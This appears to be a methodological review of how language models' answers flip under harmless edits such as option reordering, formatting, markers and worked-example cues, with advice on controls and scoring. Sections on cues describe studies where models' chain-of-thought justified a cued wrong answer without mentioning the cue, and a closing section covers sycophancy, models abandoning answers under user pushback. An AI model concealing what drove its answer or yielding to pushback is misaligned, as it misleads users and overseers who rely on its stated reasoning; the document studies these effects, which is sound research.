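Alur and colleagues conjecture that reasoning before an answer may help partly because it supplies extra tokens, regardless of their content. They didn't test this on language models. But reasoning does come after the whole prompt, so its tokens can draw on every option and on any passage. Ok and Lee gave models the same kind of access by repeating the options after the passage.

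Reasoning can also widen the content gap. If a calculation raises the right option's lead from 0.2 points to 3, a preference of 0.5 for A no longer changes the answer. This would explain why GPT-5.4 became much more consistent at high reasoning effort on reworded and reshuffled problems.

But a model that reasons first still reads the options in the given order and usually has to end with a letter. A preference that changes an early step can also lead to a different argument, which supports a different option. The final letter may be nearly certain in both orders even though the answer has flipped, so a wide gap between the options at the end of the reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Something like this may have happened to the nine-billion-parameter model that flipped more often on questions about stereotypes when it reasoned first, although random variation in the longer replies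 could have contributed.

Ok and colleagues also had open-weight models reason step by step. Less accurate models still tended to have flipping answers that fell more unevenly across the answer letters. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this unevenness was −0.42 with reasoning and −0.40 without it. These correlations don't measure how often answers flipped, so reasoning may still have made flips rarer.

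The reasons a model gives for its answer are weak evidence of what caused it. The model generates them from the same prompt, so they can also depend on the order. Phi-3-mini answered A to the radiator question every time, so if it had to justify its answers, it would need a different argument for each ordering. Each argument could be entirely about radiators, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell that the model always chose A.

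Detecting an effect of order requires comparing the answers to two prompts, so a single reply is not enough. A reason stated in the reply can still suggest what to test. If part of the stated reason is that an option came first, a researcher can move that option and see whether the answer changes.

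## Markers and answer patterns that become cues

Reordering the options of one question gives a model no information about the answer. But reordering can create a cue when the prompt also contains worked examples, which are earlier questions shown with their correct answers. If someone reorders the options in every example so that the correct one is always at A, the pattern suggests that the next answer is A too, even though each edit is harmless by itself.

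The position is then a cue, a prompt feature that has no relevant meaning but correlates with an answer and can therefore steer the model. A small black square can become a cue in the same way. It carries no information when it appears beside all four options of the radiator question, but it does when it marks the correct option in four worked examples, because random placement among four options would produce that pattern with a probability of only 1 in 256.

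When worked examples mark the correct option, a model that picks the marked option in the next question has learned a pattern from the examples, as they are meant to teach. If that option is wrong, the model has still failed, because the marker has no bearing on the question about radiators. But this failure is different from changing an answer after an edit that carries no information, and a plain flip rate doesn't separate the two.

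### Worked examples whose answer is always A

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested the position pattern in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to the summary in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), when the answer in the examples was always A, models wrote reasoning that justified A on a new question. The reasoning didn't mention the pattern, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the examples had affected the answer.

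A matched control for this test keeps the same examples but spreads their correct answers across the answer letters. The final question must be identical in both prompts, with a wrong option at A. Phi-3-mini, which answered A to the radiator question in every order, might well choose A in both prompts, which would not show that the examples influenced it. The effect of the pattern is measured only by how many more times the model chooses A than it does with the control.

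The pattern works better on some models than others. Chua and colleagues tried it on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and left it out of their main tests because the effect was too weak to be useful. They give no figure, so the effect may not have been zero.

### A square beside the correct option

A visible mark had a much larger effect on the same model. Chua and colleagues put a black square next to the correct option in each worked example and next to a wrong option in the final question. They used 600 questions, 150 from each of four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 chose the marked wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% when given the question alone. Its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%.

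The 12.5% is about the rate expected by chance. The model got 38.3% of the plain questions wrong, so if its errors were spread evenly across three wrong options, each would receive about 12.8% of the answers.

On one economics question, the correct answer was that personal income exceeds national income. GPT-3.5 chose it when there were no squares. When a square appeared beside the claim that disposable personal income exceeds personal income, the model wrote ten steps of reasoning, which included the correct answer and the fact that disposable income is personal income minus taxes. It then concluded that disposable income exceeds personal income.

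The team read 55 answers that followed the square, and none of them mentioned it. With a sample of that size, the true share of answers that mention it could still be as high as about 5%.

The 52-point difference is hard to interpret because the plain prompt had no worked examples and no squares. The examples showed answers without any reasoning, which may have changed some of the model's answers. The lone square in the final question may also have made the model more likely to choose the marked option, whatever the examples looked like.

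Another of the team's tests suggests that drawing attention to an option can affect the answer even without a pattern. They added a "fun fact" about one wrong option, such as that its first character is "i", the ninth letter of the alphabet. The prompt warned that the fact might be irrelevant and included no worked examples. GPT-3.5 still chose that option 14 points more often than it did without the fact. A sentence is more conspicuous than a square, so this isn't an estimate of a lone square's effect. But given this result, the learned pattern probably accounts for most of the 52 points, though not all of them.

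### Controls for a marker

To separate these effects, a researcher can pick one wrong option in each question as the target, then count how often the model chooses it under four prompts. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Prompt | Marks in the worked examples | Marks in the final question | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | None | 12% |
| All marked | Every option | Every option | 13% |
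| Random marks | One option, at random | The target | 20% |
| Cue | The correct option | The target | 62% |

All four prompts contain the same examples, so the examples can't explain the differences. Marking every option adds visual clutter without singling anything out, and here it makes almost no difference to the target. The 7 points between "all marked" and "random marks" come from singling out the target. The last 42 points come from the pattern, because the last two prompts have the same final question and one mark per example.

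The clutter could still change many answers without favoring the target. To detect this, the researcher also needs the flip rate between the first two prompts and the noise floor.

"Random" marks need care when there are only a few examples. With four options, the mark should fall on the correct one in a quarter of the examples, which means exactly one example out of four. If the researcher marks only wrong options, the model can learn to avoid the mark, which would exaggerate the difference between the last two rows.

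Chua and colleagues built a control of this kind for a different cue. Each question described the odds and outcome of a bet and asked whether the person had made the right decision. The correct answer depended only on the odds. In the test prompt, the outcome matched the correct answer in every worked example but not in the final question. In the control prompt, it matched in half of the examples. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer 47.6% of the time after the misleading examples and 13.2% after the control examples.

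Both prompts had worked examples with bets and outcomes, so the 34-point difference is easier to attribute to the pattern than the 52-point difference for squares. However, an outcome carries more meaning than a square. "The right decision" can also mean one that turned out well, and the misleading examples fit that reading perfectly, so some of the wrong answers may be reasonable answers to a question the examples made ambiguous.

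### Counting only changes towards the target

Suppose that adding a mark moves $T$ answers to the target, moves $F$ answers away from it, and moves some others between the remaining options. The flip rate counts all of these changes. To measure steering, the researcher needs the net movement, which with $N$ items is

$$\text{shift towards the target} = \frac{T - F}{N}$$

Two invented results for 100 items show why both are useful:

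| Effect of the mark | To the target | Away from it | Between others | Flip rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the model | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20% | 0 points |
| Acts as a cue | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 16 points |

The flip rates are the same, but only the second mark shifts the model's answers toward the target. The shift is the share of answers on the target with the mark minus the share without it, because items on which the model chooses the target both times cancel out. Chua's team used this measure for squares.

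The shift is also less affected by random variation than $T$ alone. If the mark has no effect, random changes to and from the target are equally common on average, so the shift is close to zero, while $T$ is positive whenever the answers vary at all. McNemar's test can check whether $T$ exceeds $F$ by more than chance would explain.

The mark should be beside a wrong option. If it is beside the right one, a model that follows the mark gives the same answer as a model that knows which option is correct.

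### Hints given to reasoning models

Later work tested reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. One of the six kinds was a visual pattern, but these figures combine all the hints, so they don't show how often the models mentioned a marker.

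Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 four-option questions. For the visual pattern, he only reordered the options, putting a randomly chosen wrong one at A. The prompt had no worked examples, so it contained no pattern to learn. This setup tests for a preference for position A and provides little evidence about the effects of squares or of examples whose answer is always A.

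This reordering had the weakest effect of the six hints. Of 5,976 runs, 186 (3%) changed to the wrong option at A. When the hint was instead a tag labeled as the answer key that named the wrong option, 1,531 runs (26%) changed to that option. Such a tag states an answer explicitly, whereas the meaning of a square has to come from the examples.

Even the 3% may not be an effect of position. Young counted only changes to the target, which is $T$ without $F$, and ran each question without a hint only once. If changed answers fall evenly on the three other options, a third of them land on the target by chance, so an overall flip rate of about 9% would produce the whole 3%. Noise alone can flip more than 9% of answers, as it did for three of the models in Wang and colleagues' film-review experiment. Those runs used a higher temperature than Young's setting of zero, but Young sent his requests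 through OpenRouter, so some random variation probably remained. Counting the answers that moved away from the target would have shown whether the 3% was noise.

Young was right to leave the reordering out of his main analysis of what the models acknowledged. The prompt shows the question in only one order, so it gives the model no evidence that someone moved an option. The model's explanation could mention a preference for the first option, but it couldn't report the move. Testing whether an explanation omits a cue is fair only if the cue is visible in the prompt, as a square is.

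For the five hints that added text, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Another method of judging the same replies gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge counted more statements as acknowledgments. Given these possible differences, the two figures don't show that models have become more likely to disclose what influences their answers.

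The result also depends on which part of the reply is examined. A cruder keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, whether or not it involves a hint. Either way, a user who can't see the reasoning usually won't learn of the cue.

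### Resisting cues and resisting reordering

A model can get better at ignoring cues without becoming more stable when the order changes. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning with and without a user's suggested answer, then tested it on cues not seen in training. The shift towards the marked option fell from 52 to 21 points. It also fell, to 34 points, in a control version trained on the model's ordinary answers, so some of the drop came from further training of any kind.

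The team also had the model judge which of two answers was better, then swapped their order. The original model changed its verdict in 51% of cases and the trained one in 49%, no better than the control version. The team suggests that reordering is harder to train away because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. Rewording the questions also changed the trained model's answers about as much as before training. A good result on a marker test therefore can't replace measuring order flips, and the reverse is probably also true.

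### Separators, spacing and punctuation

A prompt can use "Question:" or "QUESTION -", put the options on one line or several, and label the first one "A)" or "[A]". If every worked example and the final question use the same format, these choices carry no information about which option is correct, so changing them throughout the prompt is harmless. Formatting could become a cue if, for example, only the correct options ended in a full stop.

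In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying separators, spaces, capital letters and the style of option labels. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points over several models, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B.

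Differences of this size can change which model looks better. In comparisons of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, when one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single format is fair to all models.

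Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, used almost the same set of tasks and formats to compare ways of making models more robust. They also tested two larger models on ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

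The larger models were much more stable, though their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. These models are now more than a year old.

Like any comparison of accuracies, the spread can hide many flips. Chance alone also produces some spread, because the best of ten runs scores higher than the worst even if they differ only by chance. If repeating one format changed whether the answer was right on 5% of 1,000 questions, ten such runs would have a spread of about 1.5 points, nearly half the figure for GPT-4.1.

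For some models, much of the sensitivity seems to come from how the answer is written. Seleznyov and colleagues scored the smaller models in two ways, by comparing each model's generated text with the expected answer and by comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with generated text and 1.5 with probabilities. A correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong under the text method, so an unusual separator may have changed how the model wrote its answer more often than which answer it preferred.

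The paper's title is also a little misleading, because its formats changed several features at once. One might use "A)" where another uses "1.", which changes the label as well as the punctuation. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) comes closer to isolating one feature, with two prompts that arrange the question in the same labeled fields, one of which adds explicit delimiters. A result for one model may also not hold for another. In *Brittlebench* (2026), padding the prompt was particularly damaging for small models from the Mistral and Gemma families, while another group of edits lowered Mistral's scores, barely affected Phi-4-mini and slightly helped Gemma.

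Researchers disagree about whether larger models solve the problem. Seleznyov's team concludes that scale improves robustness, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 differ from the small models in training as well as size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) argues that the instability does not vanish with scale. One of its main examples is the Llama-2-chat family, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 15.6 at 70 billion. Those models were released in 2023, and the result concerns prompts in general rather than punctuation alone. Both positions can be right if better training has reduced the effect more than size has, and a spread of 3.2 points still leaves some instability.

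## Reorderings that are not harmless

A flip is a failure only if the reordering was harmless. In some questions, the wording refers to the order or the order is itself informative, so a model that understands the question should change its answer. A flip rate counts that change as a failure. The scoring script can also report a flip when the model's answer stayed the same.

### Options that refer to other options

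Suppose that the last option of the radiator question were "none of the above" instead of "electrical". Rotating the options would then change what that option means:

| Ordering | Options from top to bottom | What "above" covers | Is "none of the above" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | heat, light, solar, none of the above | heat, light, solar | No |
| Rotated by 1 | none of the above, heat, light, solar | nothing | Meaningless |
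| Rotated by 2 | solar, none of the above, heat, light | solar | Yes |
| Rotated by 3 | light, solar, none of the above, heat | light, solar | Yes |

In the last two orderings, a literal reader could defend both "heat" and "none of the above". Most people would probably read the phrase as "none of the other options", and using that wording would solve the problem. An option such as "both A and C" is worse, because after a rotation those letters label different options.

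Hanna and Feng's *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) used a text pattern to search 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, for options like "all of the above" and "neither of the above". The pattern matched 78 questions (6.8%), compared with 15 of 1,172 in the school science benchmark ARC-Challenge. Such an option is the correct answer in 41 of the 78 questions, and it is at D in 37 of those 41.

This uneven placement can look like a position bias. In one of Hanna and Feng's tests, the models scored each option separately, without seeing its letter or the other options, so position couldn't affect the result. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 77.4% on questions whose correct answer is at D in the benchmark, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% for the other three letters. The model had to judge "all of the above" without seeing the options it referred to. After Hanna and Feng removed the 41 questions,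 its accuracy at D rose to 82.6%, which closes most of the gap.

These accuracies apply only to the one-option-at-a-time method, since an ordinary prompt shows the whole list. But any RStd calculated from the published order has a related weakness, because each letter is scored on a different set of questions. Rotating the options fixes this but makes "all of the above" nonsensical in some orderings. Excluding or rewording questions with that option before rotating avoids both problems.

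### Questions that refer to a position

If a question asks what the person in the second image is holding, swapping the images can change the right answer. A model that uses the images will then change its answer, while a model that ignores them and guesses from the wording may give the same answer every time. The worse model would then have the lower flip rate.

For this reason, Paruchuri and colleagues excluded items whose question or options explicitly refer to an image's position. This removed 52 of 70 items from Mantis-Eval but only 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA. Both datasets consist of questions about several images, so one can't tell from the type of task whether reordering is harmless. With only 18 Mantis-Eval items left, a single item changes the flip rate by 5.6 points.

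The team ran some analyses before applying this screen. In one, a judging model sorted flips by their apparent cause and put 80% of 49 Mantis-Eval flips under "content rationalization", meaning that the tested model had used the content to justify its different answers. Most Mantis-Eval items turned out to refer to positions, so some of those flips may have been correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed. The team now treats the result as exploratory and left Mantis-Eval out of the comparison with the noise floor.

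A search for explicit references to order can miss items where order matters implicitly. If a prompt shows two scans of one patient and the question is whether a tumor has grown, the reader has to assume the earlier scan comes first. Writing the date on each scan would make the reordering harmless.

### Numbers in sequence and ranked search results

Shuffling answer options that are numbers or dates can make a question harder, even though it doesn't usually change which option is correct. Gupta and colleagues suspected this effect when they shuffled MMLU, where most options follow a logical order. Someone who has calculated 37 will find it faster in 12, 37, 58, 91 than in a jumbled list. If a model changes its answer after a shuffle, the cause may therefore be the loss of that order rather than a bias toward certain positions.

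Comparing a reversed list with a shuffled one helps to separate these explanations. The orders 91, 58, 37, 12 and 58, 91, 12, 37 both move every number, but only the first keeps a sequence. If the second order produces more flips over many items, with the correct answers spread evenly over the positions, the lost sequence is probably part of the cause. The film-review experiment avoided this problem by reversing the rating scale instead of shuffling it.

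The order of search results can be evidence. Suppose two web pages give different opening dates for a museum. A model can reasonably trust the page that the search engine ranked first, but it will then give the other date if the pages are swapped. Paruchuri and colleagues presented documents as a ranked list, then shuffled them as if the ranking carried no information. Some of the flips they counted in that part of the audit could therefore result from sensible use of the ranking.

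A better test would print each document's original rank beside it and keep the two together during the shuffle. The prompt would then contain the same information in every order, so a flip beyond the noise floor would be harder to justify.

### Items with two defensible answers

Some questions have two good answers, but the key accepts only one. The radiator question is close to being one of these, because a radiator gives off infrared radiation, which a physicist might call light. Phi-3-mini chose "light" in one of the four orderings. On a school science test, though, the expected answer is clearly "heat", and the model's other choices, "electrical" and "solar", are wrong on any reading of the question.

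When reordering a prompt switches a model between two defensible answers, the instability is real, because the order determines which answer the user gets. But neither answer is an error, so it would be unfair to count the switch as a loss of accuracy.

A similar problem arises when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Paruchuri and colleagues didn't check whether the passages they showed for two of their datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, contained the answer, because they wanted to imitate real searches, which often fail to find the right page. When the necessary passage is missing, the model has to guess or rely on what it already knows, so a flip is weaker evidence that it misread the text.

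### Missing answers and refusals

Flip counts also depend on how the script handles a reply with no usable answer. Suppose a model answers "heat" in three orderings and reaches the length limit before answering in the fourth. The script will count the item as stable if it ignores the missing answer, but as flipped if it treats the missing answer as a separate choice.

Hanna and Feng limited replies to 1,024 tokens and ignored missing answers when counting flips. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked for only a letter, gave a usable answer to 1,105 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in the published order. Its accuracy was 84.5% with the missing answers counted as wrong and 87.2% without them. Under Hanna and Feng's rule, an item with only one usable answer can't count as a flip. Ok and colleagues avoided this by keeping only items with a usable answer in every ordering, but that may remove hard questions if those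 produce the longest replies.

Refusals can make a model look perfectly balanced across option positions. In *Look at the Text*, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" subject of MMLU. Its RStd there was zero because its accuracy was equally low wherever the correct option appeared.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*Look at the Text* also compared each model's first-token choice with its written answer, which a trained classifier read. The prompts asked for a single letter, but the two methods often disagreed. The table also shows how much the answers varied when the options changed places. The measure is entropy, which is 0 if the content of the answer never changes and 1 if the answers split evenly between two options:

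| Model | The two methods disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For three of the four models, the written answers varied about a third less. Part of that improvement may come from refusals, since a model that refuses in every ordering counts as consistent. All four models are more than two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Reordering the options still changed the written answers, and it did so more than misspelling words in the question did. The comparison slightly understates the effect of misspellings, because the team took a majority vote over five option orders for each misspelled question.

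Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show that a script can return a choice the model would not have made. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. The script compared the probabilities of these five numbers at the start of the reply. But on 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question.

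The script obscured this by rescaling the five probabilities to add up to one. For example, if A and B had probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0004, rescaling would turn them into 60% and 40%, although the model would almost certainly write something else. A reordering that reversed these two numbers would count as a flip even if the written answer stayed the same.

The check that Guo and colleagues propose is to add up the original probabilities of the allowed answers, a total they call the option mass. For a question with options A to D, it is

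$$\mu = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)$$

They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. Supplying the opening words of the reply ("Out of 100 such readers, about") raised the median above 0.5 in all nine models they tested. The forecasts' average AUC across three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49, which is no better than chance, to 0.62, which is somewhat informative.

A score can be useful even when the option mass is low. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the model assigned almost no probability to the words "True" and "False", yet comparing the two probabilities still helped predict whether its answer was right. Their work provides a check for flip studies, but they didn't reorder options, so it can't estimate how many published flips are false.

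### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation methods create much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 differently worded templates. Where possible, they scored the answers with both a conventional script and a second model, which compared each reply with the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the script compared the probabilities of the options.

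The measured effect of changing templates depended heavily on the scoring method. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with the script and 0.5 with the judging model. The script's lowest accuracy was 25%, about chance, so with some templates it was probably comparing tokens that had little to do with the reply. Switching from the script to the judging model also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

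On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a script that recognized equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as a judging model's, so a judging model isn't the only remedy. Reading probabilities is also sometimes the better choice. For the same Gemma model, Seleznyov and colleagues found far less variation across formats with probabilities than with generated text. This result and the opposite one can both be right, because each method fails when the prompt leads the model to answer in a form that the method doesn't check.

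The case is much weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. Only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, and the other 27% were right under some templates and wrong under others. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, only 52% had the same result throughout. The team still reads this as evidence that wording has little effect on correctness. Changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average, and some may be random variation, since the study did not measure a noise floor.

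The study didn't reorder the options, so it doesn't test option-order flips directly. In studies that do reorder them, scoring answers by content removes some flips but leaves most of them. Hanna and Feng had four models write out their answers and used a script to match the text to the options. The flip rates on MMLU ranged from 16% to 52%, compared with 20% to 55% for letters. When Cheng and colleagues scored option texts instead of letters, LLaVA-1.5-7B still flipped on more than half of the questions.

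Longer answers are more likely to produce false flips, where the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For prompts that mix text and images, Paruchuri and colleagues found that the exact wording of the answers changed on 81% to 99% of items. When they used a judging model to compare meaning instead, the rate fell by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. They didn't use a judge for the short answers about reordered passages and documents, so a change from "Paris" to "Paris, France" could count as a flip. The rates in those two columns of the audit may therefore be somewhat too high.

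### Screening the items

A researcher can catch most of these problems before and during a test:

1. Run an automatic filter over every item. It should search for words such as "above", "both" and "neither", for letters that refer to options, and for phrases such as "the second image". It should also flag ranked lists and options in numerical or date order. The filter will flag some harmless items, such as one with the option "I and III only", which refers to statements in the question that don't move.
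2. Have two people read each flagged item in its original and reordered forms, without seeing any model's answers. They decide whether the correct answer stays the same and whether a second option is defensible. They should also read a random sample of unflagged items. If they find no problems in 100 of these, the share of faulty items among the rest could still be as high as 3%.
3. Write down the exclusion rule before looking at the results, and apply it to every model. Removing items because they flipped would lower the flip rate whether or not the items were faulty. The rule can also allow repairs, such as changing "none of the above" to "none of the other options".
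4. Record the number of missing answers in each ordering and, if the script reads probabilities, the option mass. Then read a sample of the flips to check that the model's answer really changed.
5. Report the flip rate with and without the excluded items.

If a study reports only the overall rate, a reader can still work out how much the faulty items might matter. With $F$ flips among $N$ items, of which $E$ are faulty, the flip rate on the sound items must lie between

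$$\frac{F - E}{N - E} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{F}{N - E}$$

provided that $F$ is at least $E$ and no more than $N - E$. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on about 231 of Hanna and Feng's 1,140 MMLU questions. If all 78 questions with options like "all of the above" were faulty, its flip rate on the others would be between 14% and 22%, so those questions can't explain most of its flips.

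## Harmless changes as the comparison for other effects

Harmless edits also serve as a baseline for other effects. When a researcher changes an applicant's gender and some answers change, gender is a convincing explanation only if a harmless edit to the same items changes fewer answers. The noise floor is too low a baseline because almost any edit can flip a close decision.

### A gender swap and a reordering

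In a hypothetical test, a model reads 1,000 job applications and answers yes or no on whether to interview each applicant. Replacing a man's first name with a woman's changes 9% of the answers, and swapping the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, a harmless edit, changes 8%. The difference is only one percentage point, although the 9% alone would suggest that gender decides about one application in eleven.

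Chance could easily produce that one-point difference. If 45 applications flipped under both edits, another 45 flipped only with the new name and 35 only with the new order. McNemar's test, which compares 45 with 35, then gives a p-value of about 0.3.

The totals leave out the direction of the changes, however:

| Edit | Yes to no | No to yes | Flip rate | Net loss of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
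| Man's name to woman's name | 75 | 15 | 9% | 6 points |
| Options reordered | 41 | 39 | 8% | 0.2 points |

With the name change, the women get 60 fewer interviews. If the model would invite 300 of the men, it invites only 240 of the women, a fifth fewer. Reordering changes almost as many answers, but the changes nearly cancel out.

To make the directions comparable, half of the applications should start with "yes" as option A and half with "no" as option A. Otherwise, a model that prefers A would also produce a net shift when the options are swapped. If the model favored women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, the two effects could cancel out in the net shift and hide the bias, so the researcher should also look at each kind of job separately.

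There is evidence that harmless text can disturb measurements of gender bias. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns, then added a little context that should have made no difference. The models' choices shifted considerably, and their correlation with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared. The gender of a pronoun that referred to somebody else became one of the best predictors of the choice. The experiment shows that a bias measured with one wording may not hold for another, though it didn't compare a gender swap with a paraphrase.

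### Survey questions with spelling mistakes

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared meaningful and harmless edits in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They took questions from a US opinion survey and made five kinds of changes known to sway people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with statements, so one edit turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" As controls, they introduced three kinds of spelling mistakes known not to affect people's answers.

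They collected 50 answers to each version of each question from nine models, at a temperature of 1. For each kind of wording change, they counted how many more or fewer answers fell on the options it should affect, then averaged this difference over all questions. They did the same for the spelling mistakes, using the same options.

The spelling mistakes significantly shifted the answers of all nine models. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but the mistakes still shifted its answers significantly in the comparisons for three of the five wording changes. Random variation tends to cancel out in these averages, so the mistakes must have moved answers in a consistent direction, possibly because a garbled question makes a model less certain. Its answers would then spread more evenly, and it would choose options it had rarely chosen before more often. A net shift after a meaningful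 edit therefore needs a control, just as a flip rate does.

The team tested each average against zero, not against the other averages. That is enough for their main conclusion, that these models don't respond to survey questions as people do, but it doesn't show that a wording change had more effect than a spelling mistake. Both shifts can be significant even when one is ten times larger. To compare the two, a researcher would subtract the shift after the spelling mistakes from the shift after the wording change on each question, then test the average difference against zero.

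The controls also changed the comparison between models. Llama 2's chat versions, which were trained with human feedback, reacted less to the wording changes than its base versions did, but that alone doesn't show they are more robust. Where spelling mistakes had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

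One of the five meaningful edits reversed the order of the options, because people tend to favor options at the top of a written list. One experiment can therefore study the same edit that another uses as a control. An opinion question has no correct answer, so an edit counts as harmless here if evidence shows that it doesn't change people's answers.

### Rewriting the evidence in clinical notes

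Some experiments check whether a model relies on the evidence by making an edit that should change the answer. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) ran an "evidence-flip test" on 33 hospital discharge summaries, one per patient. The models had to choose diagnosis codes for each patient. The original summary supported one code, A, and Saha Roy rewrote the evidence to support another, B.

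There were two controls, an irrelevant edit of matched length and an order permutation. Each model answered every version four times. The table shows how often the answer included A but not B, for Qwen3-14B and for a smaller model trained on its written reasoning. The last row follows from other published figures:

| Version of the note | Qwen3-14B | Smaller model, average of three training runs |
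|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 48.5% |
| Irrelevant edit | 64.4% | 47.7% |
| Order permuted | 67.4% | 35.9% |
| Evidence rewritten | 10.6% | 18.4% |

The controls made little difference for Qwen3-14B, so its large drop after the rewriting must come mostly from the new evidence. The smaller model dropped by 30 points after the rewriting, but it also dropped by almost 13 when only the order changed. A good part of its 30-point drop may therefore be a reaction to any change to the prompt, though with only 33 patients the share is very uncertain.

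It also helps to check which answer a model switches to. After the rewriting, Qwen3-14B chose B without A in 44.7% of its answers, while the smaller model did so in 10.1%. The smaller model usually stopped giving the old code without adopting the new one, which is weak evidence that it understood the change.

Saha Roy also reports how often an answer under a control matched the corresponding answer to the original note. For Qwen3-14B, the two matched about two thirds of the time under both controls. Sampling alone could explain the mismatches, because the model's answers also varied between attempts at the same note. Based on the overall rates, two independent answers to the same original note would be expected to agree about 57% of the time or more. Comparing the four answers to each original note with one another would have measured how much they disagree without any edit.

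The test also shows how hard it is to make a meaningful edit that changes only the evidence. Saha Roy reviewed 80 proposed cases and rejected 47, including 40 that could not be rewritten coherently. The results apply to notes whose evidence can be replaced cleanly, which may be simpler than most.

### Replaying a conversation without the pushback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by giving up an answer when the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it in 11 commercial models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, an answer, and a user's reply that ended by asking for the answer again. In the control, they deleted the line in which the user pushed back and kept everything else identical. The effect of a line is

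$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{line}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{line deleted})$$

The control still includes the model's earlier answer, which matters because models tend to repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. Asking the question again in a new conversation would produce more changes, so using that as the baseline would understate the effect of the pushback. A control is needed because, under some conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any pushback.

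Most of the tests used 240 short moral stories, each of which the model had to judge "wrong" or "acceptable". To find out how settled each judgment was, Huang and Zhang first collected 21 answers per story. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that say "wrong", the closeness of the decision is

$$u = 1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$$

This is 0 when all 21 answers agree and close to 1 when they split almost evenly. A story counted as near the model's decision boundary if at least four of its answers were on the less common side.

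When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, the effect was 39.7 points larger near the boundary than on stories with unanimous answers (95% confidence interval 34.8 to 44.8). For a mild challenge that didn't state an opinion, the difference was 36.5 points. Both differences are averages over ten models. One of the ten, Claude Opus 5, didn't respond to pushback at any distance from the boundary.

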